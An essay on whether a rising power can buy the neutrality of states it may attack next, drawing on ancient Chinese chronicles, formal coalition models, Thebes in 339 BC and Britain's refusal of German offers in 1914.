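# Can a Rising Power Buy Neutrality from States That Expect to Be Attacked Next?

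## What it means to buy neutrality, and why the next victim should refuse

A power that faces several possible opponents can avoid fighting them all at once by offering some of them land, money, trade or promises to stay out of its war with the others. The practice is old, and so is the objection that the power can attack the neutral states once it has beaten its first opponent. A state that expects this should refuse the offer. Some states have refused, while others have accepted and fallen soon afterwards.

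### Jin, Yu and Guo

An early case comes from northern China in the seventh century BC. The Zhou kings had lost control over the hundreds of lords who nominally served them, and the stronger lords were absorbing the weaker ones. Two small states, Yu and Guo, lay south of Jin, one of the growing states. Jin wanted to reach Guo by a road through Yu. The story is in the chapter on Duke Xi of Lu in the *Zuo Zhuan*, a chronicle from about the fourth century BC. The Chinese Text Project (中國哲學書電子化計劃) has a bilingual edition of the chapter, titled *僖公*.

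In 658 BC Xun Xi, a minister of Jin, proposed that his lord, Duke Xian, give the duke of Yu a team of fine horses and a famous piece of jade in return for passage through Yu to attack Guo. Duke Xian objected that these were his treasures. Xun Xi answered that if Jin got the road, leaving them in Yu would be like keeping them in an outer storehouse. Duke Xian also worried that Gong Zhiqi, a minister of Yu, might see through the offer. Xun Xi thought Gong Zhiqi was too timid to press his case, and that the duke of Yu was too familiar with him to listen. Xun Xi went to Yu, complained that Guo was raiding Jin's southern border, and asked for the road. The duke of Yu agreed and even offered to attack Guo first. Gong Zhiqi objected, but the duke ignored him, as Xun Xi had predicted. That summer the armies of Jin and Yu together took the Guo town of Xiayang.

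Three years later Jin asked for the road again, and this time the chronicler gives Gong Zhiqi's argument in full. Gong said that Guo was Yu's outer defence, that if Guo fell Yu would follow, and that letting Jin through once had been bad enough. He cited a proverb that Wiktionary translates as "When the lips perish, the teeth become cold".

The duke of Yu replied that Jin belonged to his own clan and would not harm him. Gong Zhiqi answered that Guo's founders came from the same clan and had served the Zhou royal house with distinction, so if kinship did not protect Guo, it would not protect Yu. He added that Duke Xian of Jin had already slaughtered much closer relatives, the descendants of Huan and Zhuang, whose only crime was growing strong enough to threaten him. The duke of Yu said that his sacrifices were plentiful and pure, so the gods would support him. Gong Zhiqi replied that the gods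 cared about virtue and would accept offerings from Jin too if Jin took Yu and ruled it well. The duke granted passage anyway. Gong Zhiqi left the country with his whole clan, predicting that Yu would not survive the year and that Jin would not need a separate campaign to take it.

In the twelfth month Jin destroyed Guo. On the way home, the Jin army lodged in Yu, attacked it by surprise, destroyed it and captured its duke.

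The best-known detail of the story comes from Han Fei, a philosopher of the third century BC. He writes in *The Ten Faults* that Xun Xi brought the jade and the horses back to Duke Xian, who remarked that the jade was as good as ever and that the horses' teeth had grown longer. This detail is not in the *Zuo Zhuan*. Han Fei was writing some four centuries after the event, to illustrate the folly of chasing small gains, and he may have been passing on an embellishment. But both versions include Xun Xi's remark about the outer storehouse, which makes the same point, that a buyer expecting to conquer the state it pays can regard the payment as a loan.

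### What counts as bought neutrality

In this story Jin is the buyer, the rising power that pays others to keep out of its way. Guo is the rival, the state that the buyer wants to defeat first. Yu is the target, the state that receives the offer. Their agreement is a side deal, meaning a bargain between the buyer and one target that excludes everyone else. A buyer hopes such deals will prevent a balancing coalition, a group of actors that combine to stop another from dominating them. Even a coalition of just Yu and Guo would have closed the road.

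Bought neutrality is the target's decision to stand aside in return for something. It differs from an alliance, in which the target fights on the buyer's side and can expect a share of the winnings, and from surrender, because a neutral target keeps its army and government and could in principle reverse its decision. Plenty of states stay neutral without payment because they are far away, weak, or indifferent to who wins. The payment matters only where the target might otherwise have resisted. Yu fits this definition imperfectly. Its army fought beside Jin's in 658 BC, which made it an ally for that summer, and in 655 BC it let Jin use its territory, which is more than standing aside.

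Buying neutrality is one of what political scientists call wedge strategies, which states use to prevent or break up hostile alliances. According to Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, the most effective of these strategies use concessions and compensation to detach possible opponents, and expansionist states use them to make those opponents leave resistance to others, join the stronger side or hide.

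A buyer has to decide how much to ask of its target. *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (2022), a summary by the defence research organisation CNA of an event with Crawford, sets out a choice between realigning a target, neutralising it and bringing it back to a middle position. It advises that wedging can demand a lot from the state attempting it and that the less ambitious goal is sometimes the better choice. That helps explain why a buyer would settle for neutrality. The target does not have to risk its soldiers or declare itself anyone's enemy, so it may accept less in return than an ally would.

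Apart from the price, a target may also find neutrality attractive because it allows buck-passing, which means leaving someone else to resist a threat. Han Fei gives a clear example. In the fifth century BC, Jin itself was breaking up among its great noble houses, and the strongest of their leaders, Zhi Bo, demanded land from the house of Han. The lord of Han wanted to refuse. His adviser Duan Gui told him to hand the land over, because Zhi Bo would then make the same demand of others, one of them would refuse, and Zhi Bo would attack that one. Han could meanwhile wait for things to change. Han was giving land to the house that threatened it, not receiving a payment, but Duan Gui's reasoning would apply equally to a target that takes a payment and hopes that the rival will do the fighting.

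### Why the buyer's promise is worth so little

Yu would not be reassured if the buyer swore that it wanted only Guo and would leave Yu alone for ever. Nobody believes a promise if its maker will later be able to break it and will gain by doing so. Theorists call this a commitment problem.

When it makes the deal, the buyer may sincerely intend to stop after one war. But the target has to consider what the buyer will want once it controls the rival's land and soldiers and the target stands alone. Before the war, the buyer has a reason to keep its word, because breaking it would push the target to ally with the rival. By staying neutral, the target helps the buyer defeat the rival and so remove that reason.

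Gong Zhiqi's reply about the slaughtered relatives is an argument of this kind. The duke of Yu had relied on kinship in place of a guarantee. Gong Zhiqi did not dispute that the two houses were related, but he pointed to how Duke Xian had treated relatives who stood in his way and could not stop him. That record was much better evidence of how Duke Xian would act than kinship was.

Credibility is also the main condition of success on the buyer's side. Crawford (2022), in *The Power to Divide*, a book of eight studies of alliance diplomacy around the two World Wars, argues that states trying to divide their opponents do best when they credibly accommodate their enemies' allies or likely allies. This is difficult for a buyer whose targets expect to be attacked next, because a promise not to attack them later is much harder to make credible than an offer of horses.

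### The argument in five premises

The case for refusing can be stated as follows.

1. Once the rival is gone, the buyer will be able and willing to attack the target.
2. The target foresees this.
3. The target gives the later loss enough weight today.
4. Those who decide are those who would lose.
5. The target's refusal would change the outcome.

If all five hold, no payment that the buyer can afford is enough.

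A buyer that plans to attack the target later cannot afford its neutrality, because any payment that would protect the target defeats the buyer's purpose, and anything less is too small to make up for the loss of the state. Suppose the buyer offers treasure. If the target keeps the treasure, it loses it in the attack along with everything else. If the target spends it on walls and soldiers, a large enough sum might make it safe, but then the buyer would have paid for a new obstacle to its own expansion, which it will not knowingly do. The same goes for giving the target border fortresses or a strong ally.

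The argument needs all of its premises, and each can fail independently. If the buyer has no wish to conquer the target, taking the payment makes sense, as it arguably did for Spain when Britain used trade to keep it out of the Second World War. A target that does not see the danger will weigh only the payment. One that sees it may still care far more about this year than about ten years from now, a preference that formal models represent with a discount factor. A minister who has a private income from the buyer and a house abroad may accept the deal because he would lose little if his country fell.

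The argument for refusing assumes that the target's refusal can change the outcome. This premise is easy to overlook because it concerns the other states more than the target. If the buyer will defeat the rival whether or not the target helps, and will then attack the target either way, refusing gains the target nothing and may bring the attack forward, so it might as well accept the offer. The argument therefore has its full force only for a pivotal target, one whose refusal would decide whether anyone can stop the buyer.

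### Where the argument broke down in Yu

The events show that Jin was able and willing to attack, and they fit a pattern. *Re-examining the Meaning of Sunzi's Bu Zhan Er Qu Ren Zhi Bing* (Wu, 2019) reports that Jin annexed more than twenty states during this period, and that only a tiny fraction of the 148 states in the historical record survived nearly three centuries of war. It also quotes a Jin nobleman, Ru Qi, who listed Yu and Guo among eight states of Jin's own clan and said that Jin had become great by annexing them. He asked where Jin would have got its land if it had left small states alone.

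Yu's duke lacked foresight. Gong Zhiqi correctly predicted the outcome, including the year and the manner, but the duke did not believe him. The duke had some reason to doubt him, since, as Wu notes, people of the time thought it immoral for states of the same clan to annex one another. But he was wrong to keep relying on that norm after hearing how Duke Xian had treated his own family, and while Jin was asking for help to destroy another member of the clan.

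Han Fei gives a different diagnosis. In his telling the duke was greedy for the jade and horses and took no thought for the harm, which would mean that he gave the later loss too little weight. That is plausible for 658 BC. It works less well for 655 BC, because the *Zuo Zhuan* mentions no second gift, and the duke's replies to Gong Zhiqi are all about why he is safe. Han Fei runs the two requests together, so that a single bribe explains everything. On the chronicler's account, greed may have opened the road the first time, but a false belief kept it open. (The chronicler does blame the bribe for Yu's part in the first attack, and lists Yu ahead of Jin on that account.)

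The duke of Yu made the decision himself and lost his state and his freedom as a result. Gong Zhiqi, who had argued for refusal, left in time. Bearing the consequences of his own decisions ought to make a ruler careful, but it did not protect Yu because the duke had misjudged the danger.

It is harder to say whether refusal would have saved Yu. Jin's willingness to part with its treasures suggests that the road mattered a great deal to it in 658 BC, when Guo still held Xiayang. By 655 BC Guo had lost the town, and a diviner in Jin had predicted its ruin. Its duke had not been frightened by the loss, and the diviner expected his later victory over the Rong, a neighbouring people, to make him more reckless. A coalition with Guo might not have lasted long, and Jin might have answered a refusal by attacking Yu first. Still, Yu fell to an army that it had let in as a guest, so it could hardly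 have done worse by refusing entry. Selling passage the first time had probably made a later refusal less useful, which is one reason to take seriously Gong Zhiqi's complaint that even once was too much.

### When the same proverb worked

Han Fei also tells how the proverb about lips and teeth changed the course of the war that followed Zhi Bo's demands for land. The houses of Han and Wei gave Zhi Bo the land, but the house of Zhao refused. Zhi Bo then persuaded Han and Wei to join him in attacking Zhao, promising to divide its territory three ways. They besieged the city of Jinyang for three years and flooded it with river water. When the city was close to starvation, a Zhao minister named Zhang Mengtan slipped out to see the lords of Han and Wei, quoted the proverb, and told them that their turn would come once Zhao fell.

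The two lords answered that they knew this but were afraid Zhi Bo would discover any plot against him. Zhang Mengtan promised secrecy, and the three sides agreed on a date. That night, Zhao's men killed the guards on the dikes and turned the water on Zhi Bo's camp, and Han and Wei attacked from both flanks. Zhi Bo died, and the three houses divided his land.

Han Fei was writing a moral tale, and nobody can vouch for the dialogue. In his telling, the lords of Han and Wei, unlike the duke of Yu, foresaw that they would be attacked next, yet they still marched with Zhi Bo. Refusing would have done them no good until Zhang Mengtan's visit gave them a partner that was still standing and a plan under which changing sides would decide the war.

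Zhi Bo had a chance to prevent it. His minister Zhi Guo noticed the change in the two lords' bearing and urged him to kill them or win them over. To win them over, he suggested promising a district of ten thousand households to each of the two advisers who influenced the lords, so that the advisers would profit from loyalty to Zhi Bo whatever happened to their masters. Zhi Bo calculated that this would leave him with less than a third of the spoils, and declined.

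## How a target that looks ahead reasons

The duke of Yu thought he was safe, so his choice cannot show what a ruler should do if he expects the buyer to attack him next. Economists have studied such a ruler as an idealised player who can foresee every later move. The best-known model is in *Coalition Formation in Non-democracies*, by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008). They had in mind a junta, a small group that governs together after a coup, and in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009) they used the same approach to study when one man comes to rule alone. States resemble the members of a junta in that no court can enforce the bargains they make with each other.

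### The rules of the model

Each player has a fixed amount of power, and a group's power is the sum of its members' power. A group with more than half of the total can remove everyone else without risk or loss. The losers never return, and their power disappears with them. Any group of survivors with more than half of the remaining power can then remove the rest. Once the removals stop, the survivors share the benefits of ruling in proportion to their power. Each player therefore wants above all to survive, and after that wants the other survivors to have as little combined power as possible.

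No promise binds anyone, so every partnership has a commitment problem.

Before joining a group, a player has to work out what its members will do to each other after they win. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin solve this by starting with the smallest groups. In a group of two, the stronger player has more than half the power and removes the weaker one. A group of three holds together if no member outweighs the other two combined. Any two members could remove the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because it would be removed next. A group of four holds together unless one member outweighs the other three combined, or three members have a majority and would hold together by themselves. The same reasoning extends to groups of any size.

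In a self-enforcing coalition, no subgroup is both able and willing to remove the other members. A subgroup is willing only if it would itself hold together afterwards. If several self-enforcing coalitions have a majority, the one with the least total power forms, because its members get the largest shares.

In Polborn and Polborn's *Power Consolidation* (2025), the players reach the final coalition in a single step, because anyone who would be removed in a second round refuses to take part in the first round of removals.

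### Who survives

The examples name each player after its power. Among Three, Four and Five, any two together outweigh the other. But if Four helps Five remove Three, Five then removes Four. If Three helps Five remove Four, or helps Four remove Five, the remaining player then removes Three. In each case, the player that would be removed next refuses to help, so all three survive. If Five is the buyer, it cannot recruit either of the others, although both would at first gain a larger share.

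With Ten added, Three, Four and Five together have 12, which is enough to remove it, and we have just seen that the three form a stable group. Ten would like to split them, but it cannot offer any of them safety. Even if Four and Five, the strongest pair, helped Ten remove Three, they would have only 9 between them, and Ten would then remove both. Four and Five know this, so they join Three and remove Ten.

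With Two, Four, Seven and Ten, the strongest player does much better, even though the others now have 13 between them rather than 12. Two and Four will not join an attack on Ten, because Seven would outweigh the two of them together once Ten had gone. Ten can instead form a coalition with Four and Seven, and Two loses. Four and Seven are safe in joining because they have 11 together, enough to stop Ten from removing them.

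In the last example, Three, Four, Five, Ten and Twenty all survive. The four weaker players together have 22, a slight majority. If any of them disappears, even Three, the others have at most 19 and Twenty takes sole control. So none of the four will help Twenty remove another. Each is a pivotal target, because the other three depend on its survival.

### Why a target may want the buyer restrained but not destroyed

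The four weaker players could also use their majority to remove Twenty, but Ten would refuse to help. Once Twenty had gone, Three, Four and Five would remove Ten, as before. While Twenty remains, those three need Ten, because without it they would have 12 against 20. Ten therefore has good reason to stop Twenty from conquering anyone and equally good reason to let it survive.

Polborn and Polborn give another example, with powers of 20, 11, 7 and 3. Together, the three weaker players outweigh Twenty by 21 to 20. If they removed it, though, Eleven would outweigh Seven and Three by 11 to 10 and could remove them both. So here the two smallest players prefer to leave Twenty in place.

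A target that fears its partners as well as the buyer thus wants a balancing coalition that will only defend its members. Such a coalition is easier to form than one for conquest. In Polborn and Polborn's model, which allows for uncertainty about who wins, two players who would never agree to attack a third will still fight together if the third attacks them both, as long as doing so improves their chances. The opponents' distrust of each other therefore protects a strong buyer from destruction but does not leave it free to act as it likes.

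### When the payment is itself power

In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, players cannot give power away. A real buyer can hand over a province, a fortress or a fleet, which the target could later use against the buyer. The following example, constructed for this report rather than taken from the literature, illustrates what that changes.

A buyer with power B wants to defeat a rival with power R while a target with power T stands aside. The buyer starts at least as strong as the target. Before the war, it transfers power p to the target. The stronger side always wins a fight. A deal has to meet two conditions.

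- The target must end up at least as strong as the buyer, or the buyer will attack it next. If the rival's power is lost in the war, this means T + p ≥ B − p, so p must be at least (B − T)/2.
- The buyer must still be able to beat the rival alone. This means B − p > R, so p must be less than B − R.

A payment can meet both conditions only if (B − T)/2 is less than B − R, which simplifies to B + T > 2R. This means the rival must hold less than a third of all the power. If the buyer absorbs the rival's power, the target needs at least (B + R − T)/2 to be safe, so the requirement becomes B + T > 3R, and the rival must hold less than a quarter.

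| Buyer, rival, target | What happens to the rival's power | The target needs | The buyer can afford | Deal possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 4, 3 | Lost | At least 1 | Less than 1 | No |
| 5, 4, 3 | Buyer absorbs it | At least 3 | Less than 1 | No |
| 5, 3, 4 | Lost | At least 0.5 | Less than 2 | Yes |
| 5, 3, 4 | Buyer absorbs it | At least 2 | Less than 2 | No |

The powers are the same 3, 4 and 5 that held together without payments. They still do if Five tries to buy Three's neutrality against Four. Five would have to give up a full unit, which would leave it with 4 against a rival of 4. (It could buy Three as an ally, because the two would then have 8 between them. Buying only neutrality leaves the buyer to win the war with whatever it has left after paying.)

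If Five approaches Four instead, a payment of half a unit is enough to protect Four. Each then has 4.5 units, and Five defeats Three. Five's share of the benefits rises from 5/12 to a half, and Four's from a third to a half. So a buyer willing to end up with an equal can sometimes pay enough to protect the target, though a buyer that wants everything cannot.

The absorption rows are the more realistic ones because conquerors usually keep what they conquer, and in those rows neither deal works. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, a University of Hawaii dissertation, studies the related case of coalitions whose members' power changes with their share of the resource, and finds that self-enforcement can fail in specific cases.

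Meeting both conditions does not make the deal safe for the buyer. Suppose Four takes the half unit and then sides with Three, which is under attack and has nothing to lose. Their combined 7.5 units beat the buyer's 4.5, and Four can remove Three afterwards. A buyer that foresees this will want to pay after the war. But by then it no longer needs the target's neutrality, and the target cannot make it pay.

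A buyer could also weaken itself without strengthening anyone. Polborn and Polborn mention Fan's (2019) extension of the junta model, in which players can destroy some of their own power to make their commitment to an alliance credible. In the example above, the buyer would have to destroy a full unit to come down to Four's level, whereas with a transfer it would give up only half a unit. But Four would not gain the half unit that tempts it to change sides.

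### When the rival can pay too

If power can change hands, the rival can also make offers. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) modelled states that hold a divisible resource, want as much of it as possible and use it to defeat each other. Nobody enforces their agreements. Polborn and Polborn point out that an attacking coalition in this model can take part of a victim's resources without removing the victim, and must decide how to divide what it takes.

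In *The Balance of Power*, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose call a system stable when no state could lose its sovereignty. The system also has resource stability if wealth and power can shift only because some economies grow faster than others. In a system with only the first kind of stability, states may keep losing territory to each other for a long time without any of them disappearing.

According to Polborn and Polborn, stability in the 1990 model requires one state to hold exactly half of all resources. The same example shows why. Suppose Five and Four are about to divide Three's resources. Three can cede one unit to Five, which leaves Five with 6 of the 12 units, Four with 4 and Three with 2. Five now cannot defeat the other two combined, and they cannot defeat it. Four will not help Five gain more, because Five would then have a majority and could take everything. Four might want to seize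 Three's last 2 units, but it would need Five's support, and any resources it gave Five in return would put Five above half.

Three has lost a third of its resources but kept its independence. The rising power has as much as it could safely have got from a deal with Four, without fighting a war. Here the intended victim gives resources to the rising power, which works only because the transfer brings the rising power to the point where everyone else must resist any further gain. A smaller concession would leave room for another deal at Three's expense, and a larger one would give the rising power control of the whole system.

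Niou and Ordeshook conclude that anarchy yields stability in at least one abstract world. The working-paper version, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, compares that world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. The comparison is apt, since no real state can measure its neighbours' strength well enough to stop at exactly half the total.

Jordan (2003), in *Majority rule with dollar voting*, reached a similar result for a game in which wealth is the only source of power and any group with more than half of it can take everything. Nobody can upset a division in which one player owns everything or two players own half each. Some other divisions survive because players who upset them could be robbed next. If four players have a quarter each, any two have only half, so they need a third to rob the fourth. But once those three have a third each, two of them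 can rob the other and end up with half each. Any of the three could be the one left with nothing, so each has reason to refuse to join the first robbery. Three equal players lack this protection, because two of them can take everything at once and then be safe from each other. Jordan finds that the stable divisions are those in which one player has half the wealth, or in which 2, 4, 8 or some other power of two players share it equally.

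Equality has the same effect here as the payment had in the illustration. Two exactly equal players are safe from each other because neither can remove the other. Real powers are seldom exactly equal, and in the junta model a slight difference can reverse the result for three players. If their powers are 3, 3 and 4, the two weaker players remove the strongest and stop, but if their powers are 3, 3.1 and 4, no one is removed.

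*Pillage and property* (Jordan, 2006) extends the approach to a class of games in which any coalition can rob any less powerful one with certainty and without losing anything. The stable divisions can again be understood as those that survive when players look ahead. *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (Jordan and Obadia, 2015) presents a later variant that is closer to bought neutrality because it allows for bystanders. A coalition needs a majority only of the players whom the robbery directly affects. In the junta model, by contrast, everyone outside the attacking group counts as an opponent, so a target that only stood aside would not help the buyer.

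### When the stronger side can lose

All these models make the outcome of a fight certain. Polborn and Polborn make it uncertain, and much of the stability disappears. In their model, an attacking side with power a beats a defending side with power d with probability a^α/(a^α + d^α). The exponent α measures how much strength matters. At α = 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the power, and at very high values the stronger side almost always wins, as in the junta model. The winners keep their old power and may then fight each other. A third player can join either side or stay out.

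With 3, 4 and 5 again and α set to 2, an attack by Five on Three succeeds 25 times in 34, or about 74% of the time. Four can help Three or wait to fight the winner. Its chance of being the last survivor is about 42% if it helps and about 46% if it waits, and both are better than the third of the benefits it gets in peace. Five also gains, because its chance of surviving both fights is about 45%, against a peacetime share of 42%. So Five attacks and Four stands aside without payment, knowing that it will have to fight the winner.

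Four does better to wait because it skips a dangerous battle and the winner comes out of that battle no stronger. If the winner took over the loser's power, Four would face an opponent with a power of 8 and have only a 20% chance of winning, so it would do better to help Three. Whether conquest strengthens the buyer therefore matters here too, and Polborn and Polborn leave that question for later work. The strongest player attacks alone only when α is between about 1.2 and 2, a fairly narrow range, and the example is at the edge of it.

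This pattern has been compared with the end of the Second Triumvirate, the pact under which Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus divided power in Rome. Octavian moved against Lepidus, by far the weakest of them, in 36 BC. Antony did not intervene, and Octavian later defeated him as well. The case fits the model reasonably well, though we cannot tell from it whether Antony made the calculation.

When strength matters more, with α at 8, the middle player, Four, becomes the main danger. Four and Five still cannot agree to attack Three, and Three will not agree to attack Five, but Four can attack Five without anyone's agreement. Three would have preferred peace, which gave it a quarter of the benefits, but Four's attack rules that out. Three's chance of being the last survivor is about 9% if it joins Four but under 3% if it stays out, because it would then probably have to face Five. So it joins,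 and Four wins everything about 85% of the time.

This is a serious problem for the junta model's main result. Three's refusal protected everyone only because a majority had to agree to an attack beforehand. Polborn and Polborn find that almost no distribution of power among three players is stable once α exceeds about 20, although fights are then nearly as predictable as Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin assume. Stable distributions exist at lower values but are rare and require substantial differences between all three players. Even if the target would have refused an offer of partnership in advance, a buyer may therefore be able to start a war and leave the target to choose between bad options.

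Polborn and Polborn show that the destruction caused by war can hurt the target. It makes the buyer's second war less attractive, which can make the first war possible. In their example, the players hold 10%, 40% and 50% of the power, α is 2.2, and there is peace if fighting destroys nothing. If a fight instead destroys part of the prize, and more of it the more evenly matched the sides are, the strongest player attacks the weakest and the middle one stands aside. The middle player can do so safely because a war between the two stronger players would be too destructive to be worth starting, so the buyer's promise to stop is believable.

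### Time and divided governments

The junta model also gives no value to delay, which affects how far it applies to real targets. Its players care only about who survives at the end, so a removal that comes second matters as much as one that comes first. A real target may have years of peace between its rival's defeat and its own, and how much it values those years depends on its discount factor.

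The second is that each player decides as one person. This is reasonable for a general in a junta, who makes his own choice and loses his own position, but less so for a state, whose ministers may not share its fate. None of these models can represent Zhi Guo's plan to bribe the advisers of Han and Wei, because the players in them have no advisers.

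## Targets that refused: Thebes in 339 BC and Britain in 1914

In the junta model, a target refuses only because it would be removed next. Real governments usually have several reasons, and the reasons they announce may not be the ones they acted on. To show that the fear of being next caused a refusal, a historian needs evidence that the buyer made a genuine offer, that someone involved in the decision predicted beforehand that the buyer would use its victory against the target, and that no other motive was strong enough to produce the refusal without that fear.

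That last point is usually impossible to prove, but the course of the bargaining can provide evidence. If a buyer improves its offer several times and each improvement removes an objection, the objection that remains is probably the one that mattered.

### Philip's offer to Thebes

Philip II of Macedon had fought Athens on and off for much of the twenty years before 339 BC. He did not control the sea, and Demosthenes explained in *On the Crown* (1926 translation) that Philip could reach Attica, the territory of Athens, by land only if the Thessalians followed him and Thebes let him pass. The Thessalians were already on his side, so Thebes was the key target.

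Late in 339 BC Philip marched south, officially to punish the town of Amphissa for sacrilege, and occupied Elatea, on the road to Thebes and Athens. According to Demosthenes's *On the Crown*, he was sure that the two old enemies would never come to terms. His envoys spoke first in the Theban assembly because Thebes was his ally. Demosthenes says they asked the Thebans to repay Philip's past favours and punish Athens for past injuries, either by joining the invasion of Attica or by giving his army free passage. They promised that cattle, slaves and other loot from Attica would come into Boeotia, the region around Thebes. They warned that if Thebes sided with Athens, the war would ravage Boeotia instead.

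Demosthenes, who led the opposition to Philip in Athens, had come to Thebes with a rival offer, and Thebes accepted it. The terms come from his enemy Aeschines, who attacked him in the summer of 330 BC for the failure of his policy against Macedon (Livius, *Aeschines on Alexander*). In *The Speeches of Aeschines* (1919 translation), Aeschines complained that Demosthenes had made Athens pay two thirds of the cost of the war, had in practice given Thebes the command on land, and had accepted Theban control over the rest of Boeotia.

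The best evidence of why Thebes chose Athens would be the Thebans' own reply, which a clerk read out at the trial, but no copy survives. Demosthenes told the jury that the Thebans' choice had honoured Athens for its valour, righteousness and sobriety, a claim that would have pleased Athenian jurors. He declined to repeat what he had said in Thebes.

Demosthenes did recount what he had told the Athenians when the news from Elatea arrived. He had argued that Philip already had the Thebans he could win by fraud or corruption, and had brought his army close to embolden them and frighten the rest. He had also warned that the danger would reach Thebes before it reached Athens. He made this forecast before Thebes decided, and very probably repeated it there, but he was an Athenian who wanted an ally.

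Aeschines is more useful here, although he was trying to deny his rival Demosthenes any credit. He said that the crisis, fear and the need for an alliance, not Demosthenes, had brought the Athenians into Thebes. He pointed out that Philip had taken the town of Nicaea from Thebes and given it to the Thessalians, and had then brought the war close to Thebes itself. Like Gong Zhiqi's reminder about the slaughtered relatives, this showed how the buyer treated its friends. It also supported Aeschines's complaint about the terms of the alliance, since frightened Thebans should have settled for less.

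In a third version, fear gave Thebes a reason to accept Philip's offer. Plutarch's *Life of Demosthenes* drew on the historian Theopompus, who thought that the Thebans knew where their interest lay and dreaded another war because they had suffered badly in the last one. According to Theopompus, Demosthenes's eloquence made them forget fear, calculation and gratitude and choose the honourable course. Theopompus disliked Demosthenes and may have wanted to make the alliance look irrational. But he was right that Thebes had to fear both Philip's army at Elatea, which was a reason to accept his offer, and what Philip might do after beating Athens, which was a reason to refuse it.

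Athens's terms also offered Thebes some protection. An Athenian army under Theban command would help defend Thebes against Philip, which loot from Attica would not, and Athens was much less able than Philip to turn on Thebes afterwards. Fear of Philip probably explains why Thebes, his ally, listened to Athens and valued what it could give. We can't tell whether Thebes would have refused Philip without such generous terms, because his army at Elatea alarmed Thebes on the same day that it made Athens willing to offer them.

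The allies won two early engagements, but Philip defeated them at Chaeronea in 338 BC. He gave Athens a mild peace. The introduction to one translation of Demosthenes records that he returned the Athenian prisoners without ransom, guaranteed the city's independence and gave it Oropus, which he took from Thebes. Thebes had to accept a Macedonian garrison. Philip treated the city that had changed sides more harshly than his original enemy. Thebes might have done better to let him through, but it would then have depended entirely on his goodwill, with Athens beaten and his army already in Boeotia.

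Thebes's refusal would have been more likely to succeed some years earlier. In the war that ended in 346 BC, Thebes had sided with Philip against the Phocians, its neighbours to the west, and so, like Yu, had helped to remove its own outer defence before it saw the danger. The Phocians' defeat gave Philip control of the pass at Thermopylae and opened the way to Elatea.

### Crowe's forecast

Much more evidence survives about Britain's refusal in 1914. Germany was the buyer, and its main rival was France, with Russia fighting on France's side. The forecast goes back at least to 1 January 1907, when Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, completed his secret *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany*. He argued that a country which is strong on land, economically efficient and eager to expand endangers its neighbours' independence, and that only an equally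 strong rival or a defensive league can check it. He added that a dominant sea power could provoke such a league too, so Britain had to defend other nations' independence if it wanted them to tolerate its navy.

Crowe set out two readings of German policy. Germany might be deliberately seeking to dominate Europe and the seas, which would eventually threaten Britain's existence, or it might have no clear plan and be promoting its trade and culture wherever it found an opening. He saw a flaw in the first reading, because a Germany that meant to destroy British power should have kept Britain friendly until it was ready to strike, and it had not.

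Crowe thought Britain could act without choosing between the two readings, because unplanned growth could turn into a deliberate bid for domination at any stage. Even if it never did, it could leave Germany in a position just as threatening as one gained by conquest. He accepted that Germany might give honest assurances and still be unable to keep them, which is the commitment problem again.

Crowe did not want Germany reduced to a weak power, because France and Russia might then become dominant. Ten spared Twenty for a similar reason in the junta model. Crowe was willing to let Germany expand its trade, acquire harbours and build as large a fleet as it liked, provided Britain built two ships for every German one. But he opposed one-sided concessions. He compared Germany's conduct since 1890 to that of a blackmailer, who returns with higher demands each time the victim pays.

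Crowe also recorded that during the Algeciras conference of 1906, which dealt with a Franco-German dispute over Morocco, German delegates had privately urged Britain to help them overthrow France. He believed that German pressure had backfired by turning a settlement of old Anglo-French quarrels into joint resistance to Germany.

Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, called the memorandum "most valuable" and sent it to the Prime Minister and four other ministers. Grey had therefore read the forecast seven years before he answered the German offer of 1914, though that does not prove that he acted on it.

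### The formula of 1912

In 1912 Germany sought a treaty with Britain that would require each country, if the other went to war, to observe at least benevolent neutrality and try to keep the war from spreading. Britain would have gained some relief from the naval race. Grey offered instead to declare that Britain would make no unprovoked attack on Germany and would join no combination with that aim. The German ambassador wanted to add that Britain would stay neutral if war was forced upon Germany. According to *Diplomacy of 1912* (1915), in the New Zealand newspaper Dominion, Grey declined because he feared for Britain's friendships with other powers.

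The clause would have raised the question of who decides when a war has been forced on a country. In August 1914 the German government published documents meant to show that Russia had begun the war and that France had opened hostilities. By that account, Britain would have owed Germany neutrality. Italy, Germany's own ally, disagreed about who the aggressor was and stayed out.

### The bid of 29 July 1914

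By 29 July 1914, Austria-Hungary was at war with Serbia, and Russia was mobilising against Austria-Hungary. That evening the German Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, sent for the British ambassador, Sir Edward Goschen. He said that if Britain was certain to stay neutral, Germany would promise to take no territory from France, even if Germany won. When Goschen asked about the French colonies, Bethmann Hollweg said he could not promise the same for them. He said Germany would respect the Netherlands as long as its enemies did. What Germany did in Belgium would depend on France, but Belgium would keep its territory after the war if it had not sided against Germany. He hoped this might lead to a general neutrality agreement.

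In return for neutrality, Germany offered Britain only promises about how it would treat other countries. Germany would have to keep the most important of these after a victory, when Britain would be least able to insist on them.

Grey refused the next day. He replied that even without taking any more of France's European territory, Germany could crush France so completely that it would cease to be a great power and would have to follow German policy. "Altogether apart from that", he wrote, a bargain at France's expense would disgrace Britain. Britain would not bargain away its interest in Belgian neutrality either. He added that if Europe got through the crisis, he would work for an arrangement to assure Germany that Britain, France and Russia would pursue no aggressive policy against it.

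The offers then improved. On 1 August Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, asked whether Britain would stay neutral if Germany respected Belgian neutrality. He even suggested guaranteeing France and its colonies, which would have closed the gap Goschen had found. Grey refused even though these terms would have met his other objections, because, as he had already said, France could keep its territory and still become subordinate to Germany. He was not turning down a firm offer, since Lichnowsky had no authority to make it and two days later was asking Grey not to make Belgium a condition at all.

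Karl Helfferich, who defended Germany's conduct, pointed to further concessions in *The genesis of the great war in the light of official documents*. He quoted Bethmann Hollweg's announcement of 4 August that the German fleet would leave the northern coast of France alone if Britain stayed neutral, and would also spare French merchant ships if France spared German ones. Grey had already dismissed the promise about the coast as far too narrow.

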